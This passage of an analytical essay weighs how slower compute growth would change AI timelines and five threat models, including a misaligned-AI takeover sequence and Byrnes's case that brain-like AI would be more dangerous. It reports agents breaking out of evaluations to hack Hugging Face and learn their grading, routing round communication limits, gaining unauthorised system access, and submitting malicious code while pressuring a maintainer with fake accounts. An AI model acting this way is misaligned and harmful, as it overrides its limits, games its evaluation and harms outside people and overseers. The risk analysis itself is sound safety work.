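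The formula also shows what an explosion would require if compute stopped growing. Suppose effective research labour grows in proportion to A^m. Progress then speeds up on its own only if αm(λ/β) is greater than 1, which with these values requires m to exceed about 1.6. If an algorithm that is twice as efficient only lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, m is 1 and progress slows. If it also makes each of them a better researcher, m could be high enough for progress to accelerate. Nobody has measured m well, and the values of α and λ/β are rough.

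Even this version may overstate what labour can do, because it assumes that enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. A laboratory with enough chips for only one large experiment a week cannot run more, even with a million AI researchers. The researchers could choose that experiment better, or learn more from small ones. But small experiments can mislead, and they led Kaplan and colleagues to advise developers to build models that were too large. The central disagreement is over how far better judgement can replace large experiments.

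The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) falls between the two extremes. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this period to last 18 months at full speed. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute doubles it. Research speed also rises tenfold over the period as AI becomes a better researcher. Gan built the model to study regulation, but changing only the growth of compute shows how much a slowdown in that growth would matter.

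| Growth of compute | Length of takeoff with Gan's values | Time for 18 months' normal progress in Whitfill and colleagues' main model |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | About 22 months | 36 months |
| Stops growing | About 32 months | Much longer, as progress keeps slowing |

In Gan's scenario, a complete halt in compute growth would make takeoff less than twice as long. This result is mainly due to the scenario's tenfold gain in research speed. Gan took the scenario's values from the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than estimating them from data. The calculation begins once AI can automate software engineering, and a shortage of compute before then could delay that point by years.

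### The evidence from Anthropic

Researchers have now observed AI speeding up research. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding 19 months (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

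The result surprised some well-informed people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

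There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the extrapolation. Different analyses of the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The measure covers well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest, but in METR's own November tests AI was weak at the judgement that research also needs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most here.

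Still, the assessment is evidence against treating compute as the only input to research. If AI labour has raised the pace without faster growth in compute, halving compute growth would probably reduce progress by less than half at a company like Anthropic. But this doesn't show that software alone could sustain an explosion. The acceleration happened while the supply of computing power was still growing quickly, and a chip shortage would limit both the experiments and the number of AI systems available to plan them. No company has yet tried to keep up this pace with a fixed supply of computing power, which is the test that would settle the dispute.

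### What a slowdown does to the risk argument

A slowdown in compute growth delays later milestones more than earlier ones, and it does not delay those reached before it starts. If compute is the only bottleneck and its growth rate halves at the start of 2028, progress after that takes twice as long. A milestone expected in 2030 moves to 2032, and one expected in 2036 moves to 2044.

The table applies this to an invented timeline with a 35% chance of transformative AI by the start of 2030. The last column gives equal weight to the possibility that AI labour fully makes up for the missing compute.

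| Transformative AI by the start of | No slowdown | Slowdown, compute is the bottleneck | Slowdown, even odds on AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2032 | 50% | 35% | 42.5% |
| 2036 | 65% | 50% | 57.5% |

Someone who expects a slowdown can reasonably push back a median forecast by several years, but has much less reason to dismiss arrival within the next two years. The chance of early arrival depends mainly on how close current systems already are and whether they can speed up their own development before chips, money or electricity run short. The slowdown might also lengthen takeoff, by a great deal if compute is the main constraint but by only a few months with Gan's values. A forecaster who infers a long takeoff from slow compute growth is therefore also making an assumption about AI labour.

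Most published timelines do not separate these steps. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that forecasts from models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. It recommends independent tests of the models' core assumptions, and forecasts that state how a timeline would change under different levels of investment. Whitfill and colleagues already offer a simple version of the second, a web tool that converts any path of compute growth into a path for the time horizon. The tool would be more useful if users could also set how well AI labour can replace compute.

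Slower growth in computing power can delay stronger AI systems without lowering the risk they pose. In Gan's model, each advance to a stronger system brings some danger that a slower pace does not reduce. Danger also builds up each month a risky system is in use, and slower progress means more months at each level of ability. The extra time makes people safer only if safety research removes danger faster than the added months create it.

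## Which risks remain if AI progress slows or stops

If AI progress stopped, people would keep using existing AI systems. Some threat models require only the capabilities those systems already have, while others include steps that no current AI can carry out. Five threat models cover most of the harms people worry about: misuse by criminals and states, accidents caused by autonomous agents, concentration of power, gradual loss of human influence, and takeover by a misaligned AI.

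If AI progress plateaued in December 2026, companies could still run more copies of their models and cut prices, and users could still find better ways to use those models. In a slowdown, progress would continue, for example at half the recent pace.

### Criminal and state misuse

AI-assisted cyberattacks would remain a threat even without further scaling, because today's AI can already help attackers pick a target, find a weakness in its systems, break in, and then steal data, demand money or cause disruption.

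*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use automated hacking software originally meant for testing defences. They run it with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with commercial models through illegally resold access. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these tools, which was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

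The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness exploited in these attacks. AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the agency also judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want.

An AI ability can exist for months before it causes widespread harm. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who campaign against building superintelligence, write in their post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a national government. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November experts still had not seen attacks rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks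 later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced the rise and dated its start to September, about six months after Mythos. One case is a poor basis for estimating the usual delay, but it suggests that attacks would keep increasing for a while after the best models stopped improving.

The best models have also moved further ahead. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two of them recently solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute has built, in which the testers had planted no flaws. If the best models stopped improving, the cheap models that many attackers use could keep catching up to them.

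Prices would probably keep falling too. If they fell fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, an attack that needs $10,000 of computing today (an invented figure) would need about $160 in three years. If algorithms stopped improving and only hardware got better, at the 1.5 times a year they estimate, the price would still fall to about $3,000 over the same period. Many more people could therefore afford such an attack even if AI capabilities stopped improving.

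Defenders can use the same models. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. The Record reports that the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, expects a "patch wave" as AI uncovers flaws that have built up over decades.

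A plateau would help here because a fixed model can find only so many flaws in a given piece of software. Once developers have used it to search their code and fixed what it found, attackers with the same model will find much less. Under continued scaling, each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed, and developers must again find them before attackers do. Even during a plateau, patches protect only organisations that install them, and new software brings new flaws. David Chismon, another NCSC official, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable.

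The number of successful cyberattacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. If cheaper AI doubles the attempts each year, defenders must halve the success rate each year to keep the harm constant. During a plateau, cyber risk would probably rise for a year or more and then fall if organisations patch quickly enough. If progress only slowed, new models would keep coming, but defenders would have longer to respond to each one.

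Biological attacks depend more on things other than AI. Someone has to want to cause an outbreak, acquire the knowledge, physically produce a weapon, and release it. AI can mainly help with the knowledge, while production still requires people, materials and equipment. Helping someone make a known weapon requires a less capable AI than inventing a more harmful one, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a separate threshold for novel weapons. A plateau might therefore prevent AI from helping to create novel weapons without removing the threat from known ones.

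The evidence on chemical and biological weapons is weaker than for cyberattacks and mostly concerns safeguards. A commentary on Anthropic's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that the company raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons of this kind, though not above "low". It had found a gap in a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous requests, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A company can close such a gap in its own product but not in an open model that people have already downloaded, so a plateau that lets open models catch up would make this kind of safeguard less useful.

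More years at a dangerous level of ability also mean more chances for an attack. If the risk each year is q, the chance of at least one attack in n years is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 0.5%, an invented figure, the chance of at least one is about 5% over 10 years and 10% over 20. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how the arrival date of advanced AI affects the value of safety work, counts this as a disadvantage of slower progress, because more advanced AI might develop protection against such pandemics. But society can also build defences with today's AI. If better defences cut the yearly risk by a fifth each year, the total risk would stay below about 2.5% however long the plateau lasted. Whether a plateau reduces biological risk therefore depends on how quickly governments build these defences.

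### Accidents by autonomous agents

An agent can cause a serious accident only if a company gives it tools, the agent does something its operators did not intend, containment fails, and nobody can stop it before it does damage. All of this happened in 2026, though without catastrophic results.

In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation was grading them, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). Other OpenAI agents got around restrictions on communication by using an old wiki, and some attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software.

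Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred in security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

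Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. At that rate, one per 47,000 transcripts, a million similar runs would produce about 21 incidents. This projection is crude, since fixing one configuration error could prevent most of them, but it shows how a rare failure can happen often when companies run agents in large numbers. Anthropic later found the fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

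In a separate incident in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This incident did not depend on a false belief about internet access. The institute said no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

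The effect of a plateau depends on the main cause of these incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan report that AI safety researchers largely see a crisis of alignment and expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. They place their own view between those of the AI safety and cybersecurity communities. If weak containment is the main problem, a plateau gives companies time to isolate test systems and restrict what agents can reach. If alignment is the main problem, a plateau stops it from getting harder but leaves existing agents as they are. The incidents support both explanations, which are compatible. Anthropic's four incidents involved a faulty connection, while the institute's replay suggests that accurate information would not always have been enough.

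Companies will probably also keep giving agents more access to payments, software and infrastructure during a plateau. The size of an accident depends partly on that access, so accidents could get worse even if agents did not become more capable. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after this year's incidents. A broader slowdown would similarly give companies more time to learn how one generation of agents fails before they deploy the next.

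### Concentration of power

Rulers and executives normally need many people to cooperate with them. Soldiers can refuse orders, officials can leak plans, and engineers can resign. A small group could escape these limits if it obtained much better AI than anyone else, used it to replace the people it depended on, overrode the remaining legal and political checks, and made its position permanent.

Most of this requires abilities that AI doesn't yet have. Current AI can do much programming and analysis, but it cannot run an army or a government department without people. It is a poor substitute for senior officials because it is weak at tasks requiring judgement, as Kinniment and colleagues found again in November. A large lead over rivals would probably also require a fast takeoff.

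Forethought compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, it expects rapid improvement driven mostly by software, which raises the risk that one company or government gains an advantage nobody else can challenge. Excluding futures in which AI takes over, it estimates that the future is worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 one, mainly because the risk of extreme concentration of power is lower.

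The estimate for 2045, however, is lower than the one for 2027, mainly because China and other authoritarian governments would have more influence. The 2035 figure is 55% to 90% higher than the one for 2045. Forethought describes the note as rough and says it is less confident in the conclusions, which also depend on the authors' political judgements. The calculation is more useful for showing that delay has two opposing effects than for its exact percentages.

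A plateau would make a decisive lead unlikely, because rivals could catch up with a leader that had stopped improving. It would do less to reduce the risk from governments that are already authoritarian. Today's AI can read and summarise huge numbers of messages, which would once have required a large staff. Such a government could use cheaper copies of existing models to watch its citizens more closely, even if those models could never give it control over other countries.

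### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose influence without anyone seizing power. Companies and governments hand tasks to AI because it does them more cheaply. Workers lose bargaining power, and fewer people understand the work well enough to check it. Institutions then have less reason to respond to what people want. Eventually they depend on AI so heavily that nobody can reverse the process. This can happen without any group planning it and without the AI being misaligned.

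Organisations are already handing tasks to AI, but the later stages of this handover require AI that can replace people in nearly all important work. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June and saw it misread some nuanced instructions and prioritise information poorly in an open-ended research task. If leading models kept these weaknesses, employers would still need people for much of the work of setting goals and judging results, and those people would keep some power to object.

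Even if AI progress plateaued, adoption could continue for a decade, because many organisations have barely begun to use what existing models can do. In Forethought's 2035 case, AI at today's level or better has spread throughout the economy by the time AI research is fully automated. Forethought thinks this might improve government decisions and help people coordinate, though AI-generated propaganda could have the opposite effect. It tentatively expects wider use to do more good than harm.

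Of the five threat models, a slowdown probably changes this one the least. The threat comes from many small decisions to delegate, and slower progress spreads those decisions over more years. Governments would have more time to pass laws that keep people in charge of important decisions, but people would also have more time to get used to depending on AI, which could make such laws harder to pass. A plateau would help more because it could leave some kinds of work permanently beyond AI.

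### Takeover by a misaligned AI

A takeover could happen in these steps:

1. Training gives an AI goals that its developers did not intend.
2. The developers test the AI and fail to notice.
3. The AI gets access to important computers, money or people.
4. It carries out a long plan without anyone discovering it (beyond today's AI).
5. It defeats human attempts to take back control (beyond today's AI).

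The marks on the last two steps reflect outside evaluators' best guess. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July. They tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

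They also had little confidence that their methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

The reason for a low estimate matters as much as the estimate. We can write the risk as a product:

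P(takeover) = P(M) × P(A | M) × P(F | M, A)

M means that an AI has goals that would lead it to take over, A means that it can do so unless safeguards stop it, and F means that the safeguards fail. The table compares two hypothetical cases with the same current risk.

| Why the risk is low | P(M) | P(A given M) | P(F given M and A) | Current risk | Risk if the AI becomes fully able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
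| The AI is not able enough | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 5% |
| The AI is very probably aligned | 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

METR's verdict is closer to the first row. It would remain valid during a plateau because the models would not become more capable. Each further year of use would add evidence that they cannot take over, and companies could use the time to improve alignment and safeguards. Under continued scaling, the main reason for the low estimate disappears. The second row is safer only if stronger models are as well aligned as current ones, which developers would have to show again for each generation.

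METR and Anthropic have already revisited such verdicts several times. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be low, partly because of the models' limited capabilities and partly because of experience with earlier models. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". It was confident in this partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. By August, Anthropic had raised its own misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low".

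The March verdict also shows that a lack of known incidents is limited evidence of safety. An early version of Opus 4.6 had been involved in one of Anthropic's four hacking incidents that January, but the company did not discover this until August. The incident happened during testing, so METR was not wrong about public use, but it would have had less reason for confidence if it had known.

If AI progress plateaued at its December 2026 level, the most capable models would also be stronger than those METR judged in October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered only Anthropic's models as of July, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger ones since. The review agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating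 research. In June, METR had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

How people use a model also affects what it can do. Better software around the model, more copies working together or wider access could make it more dangerous without further training. Evaluators would therefore need to recheck the October verdict occasionally even during a plateau, though less often than if new models kept appearing.

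If progress slowed, each verdict would stay valid for longer. But nobody knows how far away the abilities needed for takeover are, and Cotra warns that it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even over months. Anthropic's report also lists the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. If they do, models might give little warning even if new ones arrive slowly.

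Still, Forethought gives a good reason to expect slower progress to reduce takeover risk. Many proposed defences use a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger one, help train it or protect important computers from it. These defences work better when the two models are close in capability. The advantage might not last if progress resumed with a different kind of AI, since LLMs may be unusually easy to align after learning so much about human values from text.

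### How a long plateau could help or hurt

A plateau would give institutions time to test products, change laws and build expertise. Forethought expects extra time to help most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. It expects the largest benefit for catastrophes such as pandemics and wars, followed by concentration of power. Harms that some people profit from, such as replacing workers, may be harder to fix, even with plenty of time.

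That time is useful only if people stay interested. Disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 already led some commentators to dismiss warnings about AI, and a real plateau would make those dismissals more convincing. A plateau could also reduce funding for safety work. Forethought expects safety organisations to be well funded if transformative AI comes soon, because some of their donors hold investments in AI companies, but it notes that the value of those companies could collapse in an AI winter. Safety researchers might then lose attention and funding while criminals were still learning to use the existing models.

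Governments could maintain some protections during a quiet period by making them permanent duties, such as reporting serious incidents and patching critical systems quickly. The NCSC's standard security advice would help against human attackers even if AI attacks never improved. Protections against AI takeover are harder to justify during a plateau because their main benefit comes if progress resumes.

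| Threat model | Needs AI beyond today's? | Effect of a slowdown | Effect of a plateau at late-2026 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: cyberattacks | No | More time to patch between new models | Rises as abilities spread, then probably falls if defenders fix the flaws |
| Misuse: biology | Mainly for novel weapons | More time to prepare, but more years of exposure | Known weapons remain a risk; the total depends on how fast defences improve |
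| Accidents by agents | No | More time to learn from each generation | Continues as companies deploy more agents, unless containment improves |
| Concentration of power | Yes, for most steps | A decisive lead is less likely, but authoritarian governments may catch up | A decisive lead becomes unlikely; surveillance gets cheaper |
| Gradual loss of influence | Yes, for the later stages | Similar process over more years | Continues for years, then may stall where work needs judgement |
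| Takeover | Yes, as far as evaluators can tell | Arrives later, with more time for testing | Stays low if evaluators are right about current abilities |

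## Why a new kind of AI could be more dangerous

A plateau in LLMs would delay the risk of takeover only until developers found a different learning method. In the invented example, AI built by a new method was twice as dangerous as scaled-up LLMs. Steven Byrnes, who expects brain-like AI to overtake LLMs, has argued in detail that a new method really would be more dangerous.

### Byrnes's argument

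Byrnes made the case in June 2025 in two linked essays, *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). It has four premises:

1. The human brain learns in a way that no existing AI can match, so a better learning method exists.
2. An AI using that method could reach human level with very little computing power.
3. Once such an AI did anything impressive, it would need very little further research to become superintelligent.
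4. Its motives would not come from imitating human text, so by default it would not care about people.

If all four are true, a small group could suddenly create a superintelligence that nobody can control.

Human abilities are the evidence for the first premise. Eight billion people share roughly the same brain design, and any of them can take up industrial design or learn to steer an unfamiliar robot without an engineer collecting training data for them. The brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain developed farming, science and spacecraft. Byrnes thinks the key is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units that seem to run much the same learning procedure. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how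 the cortex works. The brain shows that better learning is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that people will find the method soon, because a short genome can still describe something very hard to work out.

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He expects training to take 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10^25 steps. That would be about 2 × 10^22 steps, many thousands of times fewer than today's largest runs take. If a human lifetime's worth of computation (roughly 3 × 10^23 steps) costs $200,000, this run would cost about $13,000. He bases this guess on his reading of neuroscience and does not defend it in the essay.

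For the third premise, Byrnes suggests 0 to 30 person-years of research, at most the work of 15 people over two years. By his account, LLM developers in the *AI 2027* scenario spend millions of person-years crossing the same gap. LLMs became useful early because they could copy what people had written. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, so most of the difficulty would come before it could do any useful intellectual work. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person takes a lot of work, but taking it far beyond that takes little more. Developers could then make the new AI larger and faster, copy it, and merge what the copies had learned. He thinks the whole transition would take two years at most and might happen within a single training run.

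The fourth premise depends on how LLMs acquire their behaviour. During pretraining, a model that sees people answer a question politely becomes more likely to answer politely. People learn differently. Someone who watches a stranger queue for ice cream learns what the queue is for, but joins it only if they already want ice cream. A brain-like AI would likewise learn about kindness as a fact about how people behave, but its wants would come from its reward function, the rule that scores outcomes during reinforcement learning.

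In people, the hypothalamus and brainstem do this job. They make pain feel bad and food feel good, and Byrnes thinks they also make most of us care what others feel. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that does the same for an AI, and simple ones can go badly wrong. One program paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Byrnes does not think the problem is hopeless, since the human brain does it, and he is working on it. But he put the chance of doom at 90% when the podcast host Liron pressed him for a number in February 2026.

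One reader of Byrnes's later essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) objected that ruthless pursuit of a goal can be harmless. The reader's example was the chess program Deep Blue, which would not have sacrificed a pawn to save humanity but would not have blackmailed its opponent either. Byrnes agreed that narrow AI can be safe because it is ignorant of the world. But he expects people to build AI that can run companies and invent new sciences, and such an AI could not be so ignorant.

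### Reassurances that would fail

Several common reasons for optimism come from the way developers build LLMs.

| Reassurance | Why it applies to LLMs | Why it would fail on Byrnes's account |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual warning | People can learn from the failures of each generation before a much stronger one arrives | The AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, or even within a week |
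| Few developers | A leading training run costs about $500 million | Tens of thousands of groups could train one |
| Wide use before danger | Companies need revenue, so they sell models long before those models could take over | Developers would not need the revenue, and might reach superintelligence while still testing |
| Friendly behaviour | Models learn it from human text, where kindness is usually sincere | The AI might act friendly only while that was useful |

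Testing would also be less informative, because a brain-like AI would keep learning. It might fail a test of some dangerous skill and learn the skill a month later. Developers could not count on the new AI to help with safety research either. Byrnes expects that by the time it could contribute to alignment, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it.

The reassurances fail for different reasons, so someone can reject much of the argument and still have to give up some of them. For example, if brain-like AI needed huge data centres, only a few companies could build it, but its friendliness would still be in doubt. If someone accepts the first premise and gives each of the other three an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is 1/8, but the chance that at least one holds is 7/8.

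### Today's AI may be unusually safe

Even without a sudden jump or cheap training, a new kind of AI could be more dangerous because it might lack two safety advantages of LLMs. Forethought suggests that the current paradigm might be unusually safe because LLMs learn a great deal about human values from text, which makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. An AI trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would not start with that knowledge. Toby Ord sees another advantage in LLMs reasoning in human language, which lets researchers read something close to their thoughts.

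Both probably come from imitation. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer and ignores whether anyone can follow the reasoning. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes therefore takes today's fairly readable reasoning as evidence that imitation still does most of the work. He measures each stage of training by how much it raises the chance of success:

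bits of selection = log₂(chance after ÷ chance before)

In a hypothetical example, pretraining raises the chance of solving a problem from 10^−100 to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Pretraining contributes about 322 bits and reinforcement learning only about 10, but those 10 bits turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

A reader objected that the number of bits a model learns doesn't measure how important they are. The reader argued that much of what pretraining supplies is trivia, such as what a particular bakery is known for, while reinforcement learning may mainly change a model's goals and reasoning, which matter far more for safety. Byrnes largely agreed but pointed out that pretraining shapes goals too, since a model that has read thousands of stories in which cold people put on coats has already picked up something like a goal.

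If imitation makes LLMs safer, that advantage may already be shrinking. According to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers scaled up pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4 but have since shifted towards reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks this shift dilutes the niceness that models get from text. Bing's chatbot, which had been through no reinforcement learning, behaved very badly in 2023, but he describes its craziness as humanlike. More recent models tend to misbehave by pursuing a goal ruthlessly. If a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning already causes this, an LLM trained mostly that way could lose much of its safety advantage over a new paradigm.

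Some new methods might also be safer than LLMs. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 reply to Byrnes, suggests one possibility, an AI that keeps its model of the world separate from the part that chooses actions. Forethought's claim is therefore more plausible for a typical alternative to LLMs than for every alternative.

### How sudden could the change be?

Technologies that could make a lot of money rarely improve suddenly, because people usually find and sell weaker versions first. Byrnes concedes this but lists exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcase is a weak parallel to AI, since few people were searching for a better suitcase, whereas companies spend billions on improving AI. The chain reaction is a closer parallel because it depended on advances in physics, and brain-like AI may depend on a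 similar advance.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* challenges the premise about computing power. Many of the comparisons suggesting that people learn from far less data than AI are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent almost two decades learning how the world looks and moves. When Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that objects no longer looked familiar, the time people took to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. The brain also has around 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times the number of parameters in a leading LLM, and larger networks need less data. Most known ways of closing the rest of the gap use more compute. The essay concludes that training human-level AI would probably take at least 1,000 times the compute that the best gaming card can provide.

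Byrnes replied that he based his estimate mainly on how much computation the brain seems to do, and only slightly on how little data it needs. He added that deafblind people are basically as intelligent as everyone else, though by his rough count sight and hearing supply more than 99.5% of the brain's sensory data. That is a good answer to the idea that people learn quickly because they see so much. But it doesn't show that a gaming card is enough, and nobody has a working system that would settle that.

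In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that a simple method can still take years to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of what makes modern LLMs work, but researchers needed many years to work it out. He also thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train an AI that automates large parts of AI research.

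Greenblatt also draws a different lesson from AlphaZero. He estimates that going from a skilled Go player to well beyond the best human, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations in human ability, takes 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI that matches top humans more generally, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. The same gain would then take nearly 40,000 times the compute (10^(5.5/1.2)).

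How long AI takes to advance beyond human level depends on how much computing power the first human-level version needs. If that version already fills the largest data centre, a 300-fold increase in computing power would take about three and a half years at fivefold annual growth. If it fits on one gaming card, its developers could rent 300 cards the same day. Much of the disagreement about how suddenly AI could advance is therefore about how much computing power that first version would need.

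Developers may also combine new methods with old ones. They could attach a weak brain-like system to an LLM, or train it partly on human text, to get something useful sooner. This would make the transition smoother and might preserve some human-like behaviour. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder learning, because a system that automatically repeats what it hears has less reason to work out what the words mean. Companies would probably try such combinations anyway, since they already have LLMs.

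In the Astral Codex Ten post discussed earlier, Scott Alexander argues more broadly that progress would continue even if LLMs stopped improving, because companies would test ideas they already had and resume scaling from the same point. He also argues that a new method might not need the five years that passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, because most of that time was spent scaling up and companies now have the computing power.

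A new kind of AI could use the data centres already built for LLMs. This makes a long delay before advanced AI less likely, but it also weakens the case for smooth progress. People saw weak transformers before strong ones partly because companies had not yet built the data centres that strong ones needed. A new method could get thousands of times more compute within months of its first success. If it also used compute more efficiently than LLMs, its first large systems might be much more capable than the best LLMs.

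### What the 2026 results say about LLMs

A new paradigm matters less if LLMs become superintelligent first, but Byrnes thinks they never will. In mid-2026 he wrote that people can do a certain kind of "figuring things out" that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever". He also expects LLMs to help find the new paradigm only in the way search engines and software libraries help researchers today.

Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Someone seals millions of LLMs in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no human input. Humans in that position went from the Stone Age to modern science. Byrnes thinks LLMs as we know them could not do the same, because they struggle with large bodies of connected ideas that were absent from their training. If they could keep retraining themselves on their own discoveries, they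 would need a rule for deciding which ideas to keep. He argues that this rule would have to reward results, and that after enough centuries it would overwhelm any niceness they had learned from text.

A reader replied that developers could repeat character training (training a model to show a chosen personality and principles) throughout the process, and thought this would more likely than not keep the AI decent. Byrnes answered that this training works because a model stays close to human text, where people who promise honesty usually mean it. The further the model drifts from that text, the less reason there is to expect the training to work.

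One of Byrnes's own examples now raises doubts about his view of LLMs. In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, to show that a problem can have a simple answer and still stay unsolved despite a $1 million prize. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026 found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

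Byrnes's original point still holds, since people failed to solve the problem for 167 years. But it is now harder to believe that LLMs will only be ordinary research tools, because they might find the new learning method themselves. Byrnes says he is not sure he would care, because the new AI would be just as dangerous. He is right about the new AI's motives, but people would already have had very capable LLMs, which would have given them some warning and perhaps some help.

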